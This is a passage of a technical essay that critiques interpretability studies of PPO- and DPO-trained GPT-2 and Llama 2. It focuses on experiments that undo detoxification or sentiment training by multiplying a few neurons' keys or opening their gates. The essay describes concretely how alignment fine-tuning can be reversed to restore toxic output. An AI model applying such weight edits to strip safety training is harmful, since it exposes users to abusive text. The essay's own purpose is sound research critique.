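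A few dozen printed samples would settle most of this. The paper also doesn't report perplexity. Lee and colleagues did for their version of the experiment, and it barely changed (23.34 before scaling and 23.30 after). But perplexity can miss damage. When Yang and colleagues patched four groups of neurons in GPT-2 Medium, log perplexity stayed at 3.08 while the F1 score fell from 0.193 to 0.170.

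A more direct test would measure the average log probability per token that the original GPT-2, before PPO, assigns to the scaled model's texts, and compare it with the same average for the original model's own reviews. If scaling brought the old behaviour back, the two averages should be close. Language models often give high probability to repeated phrases, so the test should also count distinct words.

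This result was not checked with a second classifier either, so scaling might lower the score just by disrupting phrases that DistilBERT rates highly, without making the reviews much more negative.

### Whether any ten neurons would do

Multiplying ten neurons by ten is a crude intervention, and almost any disturbance might move the average score back towards the middle of the scale, because PPO had pushed the model towards one end. Scaling ten other neurons by ten and finding that the score stayed near 0.80 would rule this out, but the paper reports no such comparison.

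*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) identifies 256 neurons involved in how a model changes its answer when a prompt contains a negation, and compares them with 256 matched random neurons. Restoring the identified neurons shifted the normalised gap between the original answer and the alternative by 24.7%, while restoring the random neurons shifted it by 0.1%. In a second model, Gemma 3-4B-IT, the figures were 22.0% and −0.3%. This comparison makes it hard to argue that the result is only a general disturbance.

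The word "matched" is important. Ten neurons drawn blindly from GPT-2 would mostly be off, so scaling them would do little, and the negative neurons would look special for the wrong reason. The random neurons should be in the same layers, be on about as often, and change the residual stream by about as much. For one neuron, key scaling changes it by

(σ(10z) − σ(z)) · v

and one can choose the comparison neurons so that the average squared length of this vector is the same. It would also help to scale the ten most positive neurons. If the method does what its name suggests, their score should go up, or at least not down.

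### Scaling the same neurons in the original model

Even a good random control would not show whether scaling undoes what PPO did or simply adds negative words. If someone multiplied the keys of ten neurons that promote words about food by ten, the reviews would probably fill with those words, but this would not show that PPO had suppressed them.

The missing experiment is to scale the same neurons in the original model, before PPO. In the PPO model, scaling reduced the odds computed from the average score from 4 (0.80 against 0.20) to about 0.75, a factor of 5.3. The same factor would lower the original model's average score from 0.27 to about 0.07. If the score drops that far, scaling makes the model more negative whether or not PPO has trained it. That would be compatible with PPO having left the neurons' effect intact, but it would count against the stronger claim that scaling reverses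 PPO's changes. If the original model's score hardly changes, the stronger claim is more plausible. Prompts on which the original model scores about 0.5 would work best, since a score of 0.27 leaves little room to fall.

Anand and Getzen could have run a sharper test on models they already had, in which PPO could change only two or four layers. If the two layers were the last ones, as is the default in trlx, then layers 0 to 9 in the two-layer version are identical to the original. The six listed neurons then have the same activations as before on any given text, so PPO cannot have turned them down. If multiplying their keys by ten still made the reviews negative, the intervention's success would not be evidence of how PPO had made them positive. The paper reports the weight comparison for these models but no scaling result.

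Setting these neurons' activations to zero in the original model would test whether they produced much of its negativity. If they did, the reviews should become noticeably more positive. Anand and Getzen say in their discussion that subtracting the negative value vectors from the residual stream can suppress negative output, but they give no figures for sentiment. Lee and colleagues had already measured the effect of this subtraction on toxicity.

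PPO trained every layer of the main model, so later layers could have learned to cancel whatever the negative neurons write. If the text is still readable after the tenfold scaling, the fall to 0.43 suggests that they did not, or not well enough to cancel a signal at least ten times as strong.

### Why ten, and how stable the result is

Anand and Getzen report only one scaling factor, the same one that Lee and colleagues had used, and don't say how other values performed. Because the GELU's output feeds into an exponential, the choice matters a great deal. For the neuron with an input of 0.5:

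| Multiplier on the key | Activation | Direct factor on the word's odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 1.40 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 2.48 | 12 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 148 |
| 20 | 10.0 | about 22,000 |

If sentiment fell steadily at multipliers of two, three and five while the text stayed fluent, that would suggest that the neurons control tone. If nothing happened until somewhere near ten and the text then became incoherent, damage would be the better explanation. It would also be useful to know whether a higher multiplier can reach 0.27. When Yang and colleagues subtracted a toxicity direction from the residual stream, they saw the expected trade-off, with a larger multiple lowering toxicity further but raising perplexity.

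A recent proposal would make tests of this kind standard. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models*, sets three limits that an intervention has to meet together: how far the behaviour may remain from its target, how much the output may change on unrelated prompts, and how large the change to the activations may be. The first is measured as the remaining gap divided by the requested change. For the averages in the sentiment experiment, with the original model's 0.27 as the target, that is 0.16/0.53, or 30%. The paper has no numbers for the other two.

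Zhang also asks for a dose-response curve, a test of the opposite intervention, and a check on new prompts. The sentiment experiment partly provides the check on new prompts, because its scores come from held-out prompts. For unrelated prompts, Zhang suggests comparing the model's next-word probabilities with and without the intervention. Here one could measure the KL divergence between them on recipes or news reports. A small divergence would show that scaling the neurons has little effect on other writing.

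Random variation is a bigger concern for the restored share than for the drop. The model samples its text, so averages vary between runs on the same prompts, and Anand and Getzen report neither the number of prompts nor a margin of error. Scores between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so an average over 100 texts would have a standard error of at most 0.05. The drop of 0.37 would then be more than five times the standard error of the difference. But allowing two standard errors on the 0.43 alone, the restored share could be anywhere from about 51% to 89%.

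Sampling more texts from one model also does not measure the variation between training runs. The paper gives scaling results for one PPO model. Runs that differ only in their random seed can change different weights, so the same ten neurons might restore 70% of the change in one model and much less in another. Repeating the whole procedure with, say, five seeds would show how much that percentage varies.

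### Replications

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the tenfold scaling on a sentiment-trained PPO model. Anand and Getzen's own copy of the paper is marked as a preprint under review. Zhang includes a sentiment task, but it involves steering a frozen model, which doesn't test whether an intervention reverses PPO.

The nearest published experiment is in the EleutherAI post, which copied activations between models instead of multiplying them. The post lists two next steps: generating longer reviews while patching, and scoring them with the reward model. Both the original and the trained model are available for download, so someone could run the reverse of the sentiment experiment without new training. They would find the neurons most aligned with positive sentiment and multiply their keys by ten, both in the model trained to be negative and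 in the original. Training changed only the last two layers of that model, so they could also use the earlier layers to test neurons that training cannot have turned down.

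## The earlier experiment on DPO and toxicity

Anand and Getzen took their method from an experiment on toxic language. Lee and colleagues trained GPT-2 medium with DPO to avoid insults and obscenities, examined what had changed inside it, and made it toxic again by scaling the keys of seven neurons. They first reported this in January 2024 and later added results for Llama 2 7B, a newer model from Meta. They conclude that the abilities learned in pretraining are "not removed, but rather bypassed".

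### The probe, the training pairs and the test prompts

Lee and colleagues trained the toxicity probe on nine tenths of the Jigsaw dataset, which contains 561,808 online comments labelled as toxic or non-toxic. The probe classified 94% of the remaining comments correctly, but that figure is hard to judge because they don't give the share of toxic comments. If only one comment in ten were toxic, a classifier that labelled every comment "non-toxic" would be right 90% of the time.

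GPT-2 medium has 24 layers of 4,096 neurons each, 98,304 in all. The neurons whose value vectors lie closest to the probe's direction promote several kinds of abusive language. Neuron 770 in layer 19 promotes swear words, along with "garbage" and "trash". Neuron 771 in layer 12 promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant", and neuron 255 in layer 16 promotes "disgrace", "shameful" and "coward".

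The prompts for the DPO pairs were sentences from Wikipedia. GPT-2 wrote the preferred continuations by always choosing the most likely next token. For the rejected continuations, the researchers used PPLM, which shifts a model's activations as it writes so that a chosen classifier, in this case the toxicity probe, gives the text a higher score. They created 24,576 pairs, but training stopped after about 6,700 because the loss on held-out pairs had stopped improving.

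The experiment used the same probe to generate the rejected texts and to identify the toxic neurons. DPO trained the model to avoid what GPT-2 writes when pushed along the probe's direction, and the toxic neurons are the ones that push it most nearly along that direction. This setup should therefore be especially likely to show that these neurons matter to alignment training. The link between the neurons and the training might be weaker in a model trained on toxic text that people wrote.

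Lee and colleagues measured toxicity with 1,199 prompts from the RealToxicityPrompts collection, all from a subset that provokes extremely toxic continuations. Perspective API, an automated toxicity detector, scored the continuations. DPO lowered GPT-2's average score from 0.453 to 0.208. Given the prompt "You are such a piece of", the original model continued with a swear word and the DPO-trained model with "work".

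However, the swear word was still the trained model's third most likely next token. The paper prints three such examples, and in each one the original model's swear word stays among the top five. A model that always picks the most likely token will never write the one in third place, so a small change in the logits can remove a word from the text or bring it back.

For comparison, the researchers left the original GPT-2's weights alone and subtracted toxic directions from its final layer, scaling each one so that perplexity was close to the DPO model's. Subtracting the probe's direction lowered toxicity to 0.245, which is 85% of DPO's reduction. Subtracting the value vector of neuron 770 lowered it to 0.305, or 60%. This subtraction discourages swearing at every token, including the many where the neuron is off, so the 60% measures the effect of the direction rather than the neuron's own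 contribution.

### An offset built from small changes

After DPO, every parameter vector in GPT-2 had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. This is a looser limit than the 0.9998 in the sentiment study, since a vector could turn by up to 8 degrees, which would move it by 14% of its length. But Lee and colleagues also report an average "norm difference" below 0.00001, which suggests that most of the changes were far smaller.

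The toxic neurons' activations did fall. The researchers let both models write 20 tokens for each test prompt and found lower average activations for the toxic neurons after DPO. That is a cleaner result than in the sentiment study, where some of the negative neurons became more active. The keys had barely changed, so Lee and colleagues looked for the cause in the vectors reaching them. For the same prompt, let x be the residual stream just before an MLP in the original model, and let δ be the difference that training makes at that point. A neuron's input then changes from

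k · x to k · x + k · δ

Suppose k · x is 0.5 and k · δ is −0.8. The neuron's input drops to −0.3, and its activation falls from 0.35 to −0.11. The neuron can therefore stop activating without any change to its key or value vector. The researchers call δ an offset and describe it as moving the residual stream out of the regions that activate toxic neurons.

Their evidence includes a plot for layer 19. Each prompt appears as two points, one for each model, and the horizontal axis is the average difference between the models. This choice of axis guarantees that the two groups will differ on average. The plot also shows that individual prompts moved in much the same way and that neuron 770 was less active after DPO, neither of which the choice of axis guarantees. Plots for layers 12, 13 and 18 look similar.

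The researchers next looked for what produced the offset. They were surprised to find that most value vectors in earlier layers had moved in the direction opposite to δ. Their explanation is that most neurons are off at any given moment, and the GELU gives an off neuron a small negative activation. The model multiplies the change in the value vector by this negative number, so the change pushes the output towards δ.

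Each neuron contributes very little, but layers 0 to 18 contain 77,824 of them. If each had an activation of −0.05 and its value vector had moved by 0.001 against δ, together they would add 3.9 in the direction of δ.

This pattern is less surprising than it looks, because gradient descent would produce it for almost any training goal. Let d be the direction in which a layer's output would have to move, at some token, to lower the loss. With learning rate η, one gradient step changes the value vector of a neuron with activation m by

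Δv = η · m · d

and on the same token this changes the neuron's contribution by

m · Δv = η · m² · d

The squared activation is never negative, so every neuron's contribution moves towards d. If a neuron's activation is negative, this happens because its value vector moves away from d. The reversed value vectors are therefore good evidence that training shifted the residual stream in a consistent direction, but not that the model learned a special way of avoiding toxicity, since training a model to write about food should produce the same kind of reversal.

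There is also a reason to expect the direction to be consistent. *MetaSteer* (2026) describes DPO as steering along one direction, starting from the choice between two possible next tokens. If h is the model's final vector and u⁺ and u⁻ are the output vectors of the preferred and rejected tokens, then

log π(y⁺) − log π(y⁻) = h · (u⁺ − u⁻)

To widen this gap, training has to push h along u⁺ − u⁻, whatever the prompt. For longer texts, the formula is exact only at the point where the two continuations first differ, and different pairs of words give different directions. But the rejected texts in this experiment presumably use many of the same insults, so many of the pushes would be in similar directions.

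The paper doesn't test the offset by itself, which one could do by adding the average δ to the original model's residual stream and measuring how far toxicity falls. The first version of the paper raises the related question of whether training only the bias terms, which add the same constant for every input, could have the same effect. That experiment would take little compute, and a positive result would strongly support the offset. The drop in the toxic neurons' activations is not enough evidence, since Yang and colleagues later found that it accounts for only a small part of DPO's effect.

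### Gates in Llama 2

A neuron in Llama 2 computes its activation as a product of two terms:

m = σ(g · x) × (h · x)

Here g and h are two sets of input weights, and σ is the SiLU, a function similar to the GELU. When the first factor, the gate, is near zero, the neuron adds almost nothing, however large the second factor is.

DPO lowered Llama 2's toxicity score from 0.359 to 0.138. The model's weights changed very little, as in GPT-2, but Lee and colleagues did not find the reversed value vectors they had seen there. Both factors were smaller for the toxic neurons after training, and they say the gates "turn off" these neurons.

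That describes what happened to the neurons but doesn't explain it. A gate's value depends only on g and x, so either small changes in g added up across its coordinates, or something earlier in the network shifted x, much as in GPT-2. One could tell which by computing g · x with the original model's g and the trained model's x. If the gate still closed, the cause would be the change in the residual stream, and this model would have more in common with GPT-2 than the paper suggests.

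### Bringing the toxicity back

To reverse the training in GPT-2, the researchers took the seven neurons whose value vectors were closest to the probe and multiplied their keys by ten. In Llama 2, they tried setting the gates of eight toxic neurons to 1 and, separately, multiplying the second factor, h · x, by three.

| Model | Toxicity | Restored share | Perplexity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium, original | 0.453 | 100% | 21.7 | 0.193 |
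| GPT-2 medium after DPO | 0.208 | 0% | 23.34 | 0.195 |
| Seven keys × 10 | 0.458 | 102% | 23.30 | 0.195 |
| Llama 2, original | 0.359 | 100% | 6.095 | 0.227 |
| Llama 2 after DPO | 0.138 | 0% | 6.587 | 0.194 |
| Eight gates set to 1 | 0.217 | 36% | 6.596 | 0.195 |
| Second factor × 3 | 0.244 | 48% | 6.648 | 0.194 |

The restored shares follow from the toxicity scores. For GPT-2, the calculation is

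(0.458 − 0.208) / (0.453 − 0.208) = 0.250 / 0.245 ≈ 1.02

and for Llama 2 the two shares are 0.079/0.221 and 0.106/0.221. The abstract speaks of "reverting" both models to their toxic behaviour. That fits GPT-2's average score, but more than half of DPO's effect on Llama 2 survived either intervention.

Even in GPT-2, only the toxicity score returned to its old value. DPO had raised perplexity from 21.7 to 23.34, and scaling lowered it only to 23.30, 2% of the way back. Scaling the seven neurons seems to have added toxicity to a model that otherwise stayed as DPO had left it, since undoing the training should also have restored perplexity.

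A simple explanation for the steady perplexity is that the test uses Wikipedia articles, on which neurons for swearing and contempt are rarely active. Lee and colleagues instead take it as a sign that scaling a key is gentler than subtracting a vector, because scaling doesn't act on the residual stream directly. But a larger activation does add more of the value vector to the residual stream.

The near-perfect match between 0.458 and 0.453 also deserves some caution. The researchers write that scaling "as few as 7" keys was enough, which suggests that they tried other numbers. Someone free to choose how many neurons to scale, and by how much, can probably find a setting that comes close to the original average. A different setting might well have given 0.40 or 0.55. Like the sentiment study, the paper doesn't report results for scaling random neurons or for scaling the same seven in the original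 model, so we can't tell how much of the rise is specific to these neurons or to DPO.

Part of the shortfall in Llama 2 may arise because a neuron's activation is the product of two factors, and each intervention raises only one. Suppose a neuron's gate was 0.5 and its second factor 0.4 before training, giving an activation of 0.20, and the two are 0.4 and 0.1 afterwards, giving 0.04. Setting the gate to 1 raises the activation to 0.10, and tripling the second factor raises it to 0.12. Doing both would give 0.30, but the paper reports no result for the combination. Setting the gate to 1 can also backfire, because the activation then equals the second factor, h · x, and when that is negative the neuron pushes the output away from toxic words.

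The training data could be another reason. The paper names only GPT-2 as the source of the preferred texts. If Llama 2 learned from the same pairs, DPO trained it to write like a much weaker model. Its F1 score did fall from 0.227 to 0.194, almost exactly GPT-2's level. Some of the drop in toxicity could then be a side effect of imitating GPT-2's continuations of Wikipedia sentences, and changing eight toxic neurons wouldn't reverse that.

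### Whether scaling a key enlarges its region

Lee and colleagues explain their reversal by the same enlarging of activation regions that Anand and Getzen later cited for theirs. In symbols, the region of a key vector is

γ(k) = { x : σ(k · x) > 0 }

They argue that DPO moves the residual stream out of the regions where the toxic neurons activate, and that scaling the keys enlarges those regions until the residual stream passes through them again.

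The formula as printed doesn't support this, because multiplying k by ten never changes the sign of k · x.

The paper mentions that its formulas omit bias terms, and GPT-2's neurons do have them. Neither paper works out what difference the bias makes, but the derivation is short. A neuron with bias b is on when

k · x + b > 0, that is, when k · x > −b

If one multiplies the key by ten and leaves the bias alone, the condition becomes

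10 (k · x) + b > 0, that is, k · x > −b/10

The threshold moves from −b to −b/10, always towards zero. Whether that enlarges the region depends on the sign of b:

| Bias | Neuron is on before scaling if | Neuron is on after scaling if | Region |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | k · x > 2 | k · x > 0.2 | Grows |
| 0 | k · x > 0 | k · x > 0 | Stays the same |
| 2 | k · x > −2 | k · x > −0.2 | Shrinks |

The geometric explanation therefore depends on negative biases, and there is some reason to think the toxic neurons have them. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared copies of GPT-2 that differed only in their random seed. Between 1% and 5% of neurons had counterparts in the other copies that responded to the same inputs. These neurons tended to have large negative biases, so they were usually off and occasionally very active, as expected of neurons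 that each respond to one specific thing. A neuron for swearing could easily be one of these. But Gurnee and colleagues studied retrained copies, not the GPT-2 that OpenAI released, and did not look at toxic neurons in particular. Reading the seven toxic neurons' biases from the public model's weights would show whether they are negative.

The derivation also shows that scaling can never activate a neuron for which k · x is negative, because the threshold only approaches zero however large the multiplier. If DPO's offset had made k · x negative for the toxic neurons at every position, multiplying their keys would have left toxicity low. Since toxicity returned to its original level, k · x must have stayed positive at many positions. The residual stream had moved towards the edge of the toxic regions, or just past a threshold set by a negative bias, but not far beyond. A stronger offset could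 have made this intervention fail without changing any toxic value vector, so the success of the scaling partly reflects how far DPO had moved the residual stream when training stopped.

Llama 2's MLPs have no bias terms, so scaling g could not open a gate for which g · x is negative, whereas setting the gate to 1 opens it at every token. This makes the 36% more informative than it first seems, because no offset could have kept the intervention from opening those eight gates.

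### The KL penalty as a possible cause

Lee and colleagues suggest that the changes were small and spread over all the layers because of the KL penalty, which in their view discourages each weight from moving far. They contrast their result with work by Jain and colleagues, who in 2023 fine-tuned models on synthetic tasks and found "wrappers", changes concentrated in the late layers. Ordinary fine-tuning has no KL penalty, which might explain the difference. (This makes it odd that Anand and Getzen call PPO's effect a "wrapper" similar to Lee and colleagues' offset, since the original paper uses the two words for opposite findings.)

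In DPO, the frozen reference copy serves as the penalty, but at the setting used here, β = 0.1, the model could change its behaviour a great deal before the penalty held it back. A training pair's weight in the gradient falls to a fifth of its initial value when β times the gap in log ratios reaches about 2.2. The gap is then 22, so the preferred text's likelihood relative to the rejected text is 3.6 billion times what it was in the frozen copy. For texts of 20 tokens, that is a factor of three per token.

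The optimizer settings offer a simpler explanation for the small, distributed changes, since they should produce such changes with or without a KL penalty. The researchers trained with RMSProp, which divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so each step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate, here 0.000001. With four pairs per step, 6,700 pairs make about 1,675 steps. A weight that moved in the same direction every time would change by about 0.0017, which is under 2% of a weight of 0.1, and in practice many of the steps would cancel. RMSProp also tends to spread the changes across the network, because it evens out the size of the steps.

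Later evidence also counts against the conjecture, though indirectly. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the penalty hardly affected how many weights stayed the same in reinforcement learning. They also found that 86.5% of the weights were unchanged in a model trained with SimPO, a variant of DPO without the frozen copy. Neither result measures how far the other weights moved. Yang and colleagues still consider the penalty the likely reason for the small changes in their own DPO models, but they don't test it. The direct test would repeat the toxicity training with several values of β and several learning rates to see which of the two determines how far the weights move.

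## How much the toxic neurons explain

Scaling doesn't test one prediction of Lee and colleagues' account of DPO. If DPO made GPT-2 less toxic by lowering the activations of a few toxic neurons, then lowering them by the same amount in the original model, and changing nothing else, should reduce toxicity about as much. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested this on GPT-2 medium in *Beyond Toxic Neurons*, and toxicity fell only a fifth as much as it had under DPO.

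Yang and colleagues published a revised version in 2025, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, with Lee as a co-author. It added three newer models (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B). Across the four models, they attributed between 2.5% and 24% of DPO's effect to the toxic neurons.

### Patching the toxic neurons

The researchers let the original model write while holding its toxic neurons at their average activations in the DPO-trained model. The part of DPO's effect that this reproduces is

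explained share = (original score − patched score) / (original score − DPO score)

For GPT-2, they patched the 256 neurons whose value vectors lay closest to the toxicity probe, which lowered the score from 0.545 to 0.465. DPO had lowered it to 0.210, so

(0.545 − 0.465) / (0.545 − 0.210) = 0.080 / 0.335 ≈ 0.24

The scores are higher than Lee and colleagues' because the revised version uses a different toxicity classifier, Detoxify. The same calculation gives 16.5% for Mistral, 3.1% for Llama and 2.5% for Gemma. The researchers also tried a stricter definition, which counted a neuron as toxic only if GPT-4o judged at least one of its ten most promoted tokens to be toxic. Under this definition, GPT-2 had 59 toxic neurons, which explained 19.7%, and the other models had between 3 and 14, which explained 2% or less.

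These neurons still matter far more than their number suggests. In GPT-2, 256 neurons are 0.26% of the total, so they explain about 90 times their proportional share. The low figures for Llama and Gemma may also be partly due to the probe. A probe that mixes toxicity with something else could pick the wrong 256 neurons, and the tokens closest to Llama's probe include "en", "kommen" and "iyah" among the swear words.

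The first version challenges Lee and colleagues more directly, because it used the DPO model they had trained. Patching 128 toxic neurons explained 20% of the drop in toxicity. Only 36 of them had positive average activations before DPO, and patching just those explained 18%.

Yang and colleagues then set the activations of the 36 neurons to zero, a stronger intervention than DPO's. This explained 22% of the reduction in toxicity, so even if DPO had switched these neurons off, most of the reduction would have had to come from elsewhere. Zeroing all 128 neurons explained only 18%, because the other 92 had small negative activations that slightly reduced toxicity.

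Patching with averages probably makes the toxic neurons look more important than they are. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 on one token in twenty and −0.1 on the rest, and DPO lowers the peak to 1. The patch holds the neuron at its average after DPO, −0.045, on every token, including the one where DPO leaves it at 1. Some of the measured drop could come from removing the peaks altogether. Patching the same neurons with their average activations from before DPO would show how much.

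A second measurement in the first version gives an even lower figure. The researchers calculated how much each neuron adds to the residual stream along the probe's direction before and after DPO. Toxic neurons that had become less active accounted for 4.9% of the total reduction. This measurement counts only a neuron's direct contribution, whereas patching also captures its effect on later layers and on the words that follow.

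### Small shifts across most of the network

The rest of the reduction came from neurons that have no obvious connection with toxicity. Let w be the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. A neuron with activation m and value vector v contributes

c = m (v · w)

to the toxicity of the residual stream. DPO lowered this contribution in 58% of GPT-2's neurons and in 52% to 53% of the neurons in the three larger models. In the others it rose. Since the value vectors hardly changed, nearly all of this came from the activations.

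Yang and colleagues sort the neurons whose contribution fell into four groups, by whether the value vector points towards toxicity or away from it and whether the activation was positive or negative before DPO. In the examples below, v · w is 1 or −1 and each neuron's contribution falls by 0.05:

| Value vector | Activation before DPO | Example of the change in activation | Contribution | Share of the group in GPT-2 |
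|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards toxicity | Positive | 0.50 to 0.45 | 0.50 to 0.45 | 6.9% |
| Towards toxicity | Negative | −0.05 to −0.10 | −0.05 to −0.10 | 39.1% |
| Away from toxicity | Positive | 0.50 to 0.55 | −0.50 to −0.55 | 3.2% |
| Away from toxicity | Negative | −0.10 to −0.05 | 0.10 to 0.05 | 50.9% |

Lee and colleagues' explanation covers only neurons in the top row. In GPT-2, 90% of the neurons whose contribution fell had negative activations. In the larger models, each group contains between a fifth and a third of the neurons.

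To see whether these groups carry DPO's effect, the researchers patched them into the original models cumulatively. The table converts their toxicity scores into explained shares:

| Neurons patched | GPT-2 medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 closest to the probe | 24% | 3% | 2.5% | 16.5% |
| Towards toxicity, positive | 41% | 3% | 7% | 2% |
| Also away from toxicity, negative | 98% | 12% | 62% | 63% |
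| Also towards toxicity, negative | 105% | 41% | 74% | 85% |
| All four groups | 121% | 85% | 94% | 117% |

All four groups together reproduce most of DPO's effect in Llama and Gemma, and more than all of it in the other two. (Mistral's score after DPO is 0.191 in the paper's main table and 0.221 in an appendix. With the higher score, its shares in the top and bottom rows would be 18% and 129%.)

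The percentages of DPO's effect explained by different groups of neurons are not additive. In the first version, patching only the toxic-aligned neurons with positive activations explained 48%, and patching only the anti-toxic neurons with negative activations explained 18%. Patching both together explained 87%, well above the 66% sum. The Mistral result is even stranger, because its 256 toxic neurons explain more than a group of about 70,000 that probably includes many of them. A model that always picks its most likely token may produce the same word after several small changes and then a different word after one more, so a group's measured effect depends on what else has changed.

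The last row is also less impressive than it looks, because the researchers included a neuron only if its contribution to toxicity had fallen. That left out the 41.5% of GPT-2's neurons whose contribution had risen. Even random noise added to every activation should make the model less toxic if only the changes that lowered toxicity along the probe were patched in. Yang and colleagues call DPO's activation shifts "largely random", because they found practically no correlation between a neuron's shift and its alignment with the probe (0.004 in GPT-2 and no higher elsewhere).

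As a check, they patched the neurons whose contribution had risen. GPT-2's toxicity rose to 0.853, but its log perplexity doubled to 6.05, a perplexity of about 424, so the model was badly damaged. They don't report patching both halves at once. If DPO works through the shifts in the MLPs, patching both should bring the score close to DPO's 0.210 without selecting neurons by outcome.

The groups also depend on using a single direction for toxicity. When the researchers split it into three directions, roughly for swearing, mild insults and sexual terms, 74.7% of GPT-2's value vectors pointed towards at least one and away from another, so most neurons did not clearly belong to any one group. The selection problem and the choice of direction weaken the case for four distinct groups, but neither affects the results of patching or zeroing the toxic neurons.

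### Lowering toxicity without training

If many small shifts can make a model less toxic, applying them by hand should too. Yang and colleagues did this in the original models without using any activations from DPO. They chose the fraction β of neurons most aligned with the probe and changed each activation by a small percentage α, reducing its size if the neuron was adding toxicity and increasing it if the neuron was countering toxicity.

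In all four groups, the rule has the same effect on a neuron's contribution:

c becomes c − α|c|

Every edit therefore pushes in the same direction, so α can be as low as 1%. At 1%, an activation of 0.50 becomes 0.495 or 0.505. If 50,000 neurons each have a contribution of size 0.01, changing each by 1% lowers the total by 5.

With α at 1% and β at 55%, editing lowered toxicity at least as much as DPO in all four models. Each cell gives the score for the original model, then for DPO, then for editing:

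| Model | Toxicity | Log perplexity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 / 0.210 / 0.203 | 3.08 / 3.15 / 3.08 | 0.193 / 0.195 / 0.183 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 / 0.241 / 0.241 | 1.94 / 2.69 / 1.96 | 0.225 / 0.221 / 0.196 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 / 0.245 / 0.216 | 4.61 / 5.15 / 4.56 | 0.231 / 0.228 / 0.210 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 / 0.191 / 0.125 | 1.76 / 2.01 / 1.77 | 0.221 / 0.223 / 0.202 |

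Editing reduced quality less than DPO as measured by perplexity, but more as measured by F1. Editing left perplexity almost unchanged, while DPO doubled Llama's from about 7 to 15. But editing lowered F1 by 5% to 13%, while DPO lowered it by at most 2%. One possible reason is that F1 is measured on generated text, where small errors can build up.

Yang and colleagues call the loss of F1 slight, though it grows when they edit more neurons. At β = 80%, Llama's toxicity fell to 0.045 and its F1 fell to 0.186, which is 17% below the original.

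They also tried replacing the probe with a direction that needs no labelled comments. They averaged the input vectors of five swear words, did the same for "hello", "thanks", "friend", "peace" and "welcome", and took the difference. The results were usually a little weaker at the same settings, and in one case much worse. With β at 80%, Llama's log perplexity rose to 5.82 (a perplexity of about 340), so its low toxicity score of 0.116 means little.

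Editing shows only that small, widespread shifts can lower toxicity, though the researchers present it as support for their account of DPO. The edits all push the same way, while DPO's shifts partly cancel one another and have almost no correlation with the probe, so two different changes to a model can produce the same score.

### Why scaling still works

Scaling seven toxic neurons returned DPO-trained GPT-2 to its original level of toxicity, but quieting 128 toxic neurons in the original model reproduced only a fifth of DPO's effect. These results are compatible because the experiments test different claims. Scaling tests whether strongly amplifying a few neurons is enough to produce toxic text, while patching tests whether DPO reduced toxicity by quieting them. Amplification can restore toxicity even if DPO reduced it mostly by other means.

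A simple model shows how far apart the two measurements can be. Suppose toxicity depends on the sum of all the neurons' contributions. Let A be the toxic neurons' combined contribution before training and A′ their contribution afterwards, and let D be the total fall that training causes. If someone then multiplies the toxic neurons' activations by c,

explained share = (A − A′) / D

restored share = (c − 1) A′ / D

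The explained share depends on how much activity the toxic neurons lost, and the restored share on how much they kept. With A = 1, D = 5 and a multiplier of ten:

| Contribution left after training (A′) | Explained share | Restored share |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 180% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 90% |
| 0 | 20% | 0% |

Scaling works best in the top row, where training hasn't affected the toxic neurons, and does nothing in the bottom row, where training has silenced them completely. A large restored share therefore shows that these neurons were still partly active and that their value vectors still had an effect, but it can't show that training worked by quieting them.

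The contributions don't simply add up in the real network, but that gives no reason to expect the two shares to agree.

An experiment on the DPO model could reconcile the two claims by restoring the toxic neurons' activations to their pre-DPO levels, instead of multiplying their keys by ten. If DPO made the model less toxic by lowering these activations, restoring them should bring the toxicity back without further amplification. Neither Lee and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues report this experiment. The patching results suggest that most of DPO's effect would remain, though patching in the opposite direction can give a different result when neurons interact.

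Scaling is more informative when experimenters also turn neurons down. *H-Neurons* (2025), a study of neurons associated with hallucination, multiplies activations by factors between 0 and 3. Factors below 1 test whether the model relies on the neurons at their normal strength, and factors above 1 test the effect of strengthening them. Scaling activations in one model, even across this full range, wouldn't show what training had changed, because that requires comparing activations from before and after training.

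Yang and colleagues agree with Lee and colleagues that DPO leaves the ability to write toxic text largely intact and that many small changes add up, but they disagree about what the resulting shift δ in the residual stream does. Lee and colleagues stressed that δ makes toxic neurons less active. It can also change a word's logit directly, by about u · δ, without involving those neurons. The patching results suggest that, at least in GPT-2, most of the effect doesn't pass through the toxic neurons.

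Yang and colleagues also conclude that if DPO masks toxicity with small shifts throughout the model, small disruptions anywhere in it might bring the toxicity back. They don't test this by disturbing random neurons in the DPO models. If it is true, scaling seven randomly chosen active neurons might also have raised toxicity, and the original result would depend less on having found the toxic neurons.

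### Consequences for the sentiment experiment

Anand and Getzen say their attack works because PPO tends merely to avoid the regions where the unwanted neurons activate. Their scaling result doesn't support this, because it would look the same if PPO had left the ten negative neurons alone and changed the reviews through thousands of others.

Their own measurements give some reason to think so, since several of the ten neurons became more active after PPO. In the simple model, a neuron whose contribution rose has a negative explained share, but scaling also has a larger contribution to multiply. So there was no reason to expect those increases to make the attack less likely to work.

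The percentages for DPO can't replace the missing measurement, because the sentiment study used a smaller GPT-2, a different algorithm and a different behaviour. Even when only the model changed, the toxic neurons' explained share ranged from 2.5% to 24%. A restored share of 70% is compatible with almost any explained share, including zero.

Patching would measure how much of PPO's effect the ten neurons explain. If giving the original model the neurons' PPO activations raised its average score from 0.27 to 0.32, compared with 0.80 for the PPO model, the neurons would explain 0.05/0.53, or about 9%, of the increase, and most of PPO's effect would come from other parts of the model. If the average rose to 0.70, they would explain 81%, and Anand and Getzen's explanation would have the support it currently lacks. It would be best to copy the activations token by token, with both models processing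 the same text, because a fixed average would also stop the neurons from responding to a bad review.

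## Learning which activations to scale

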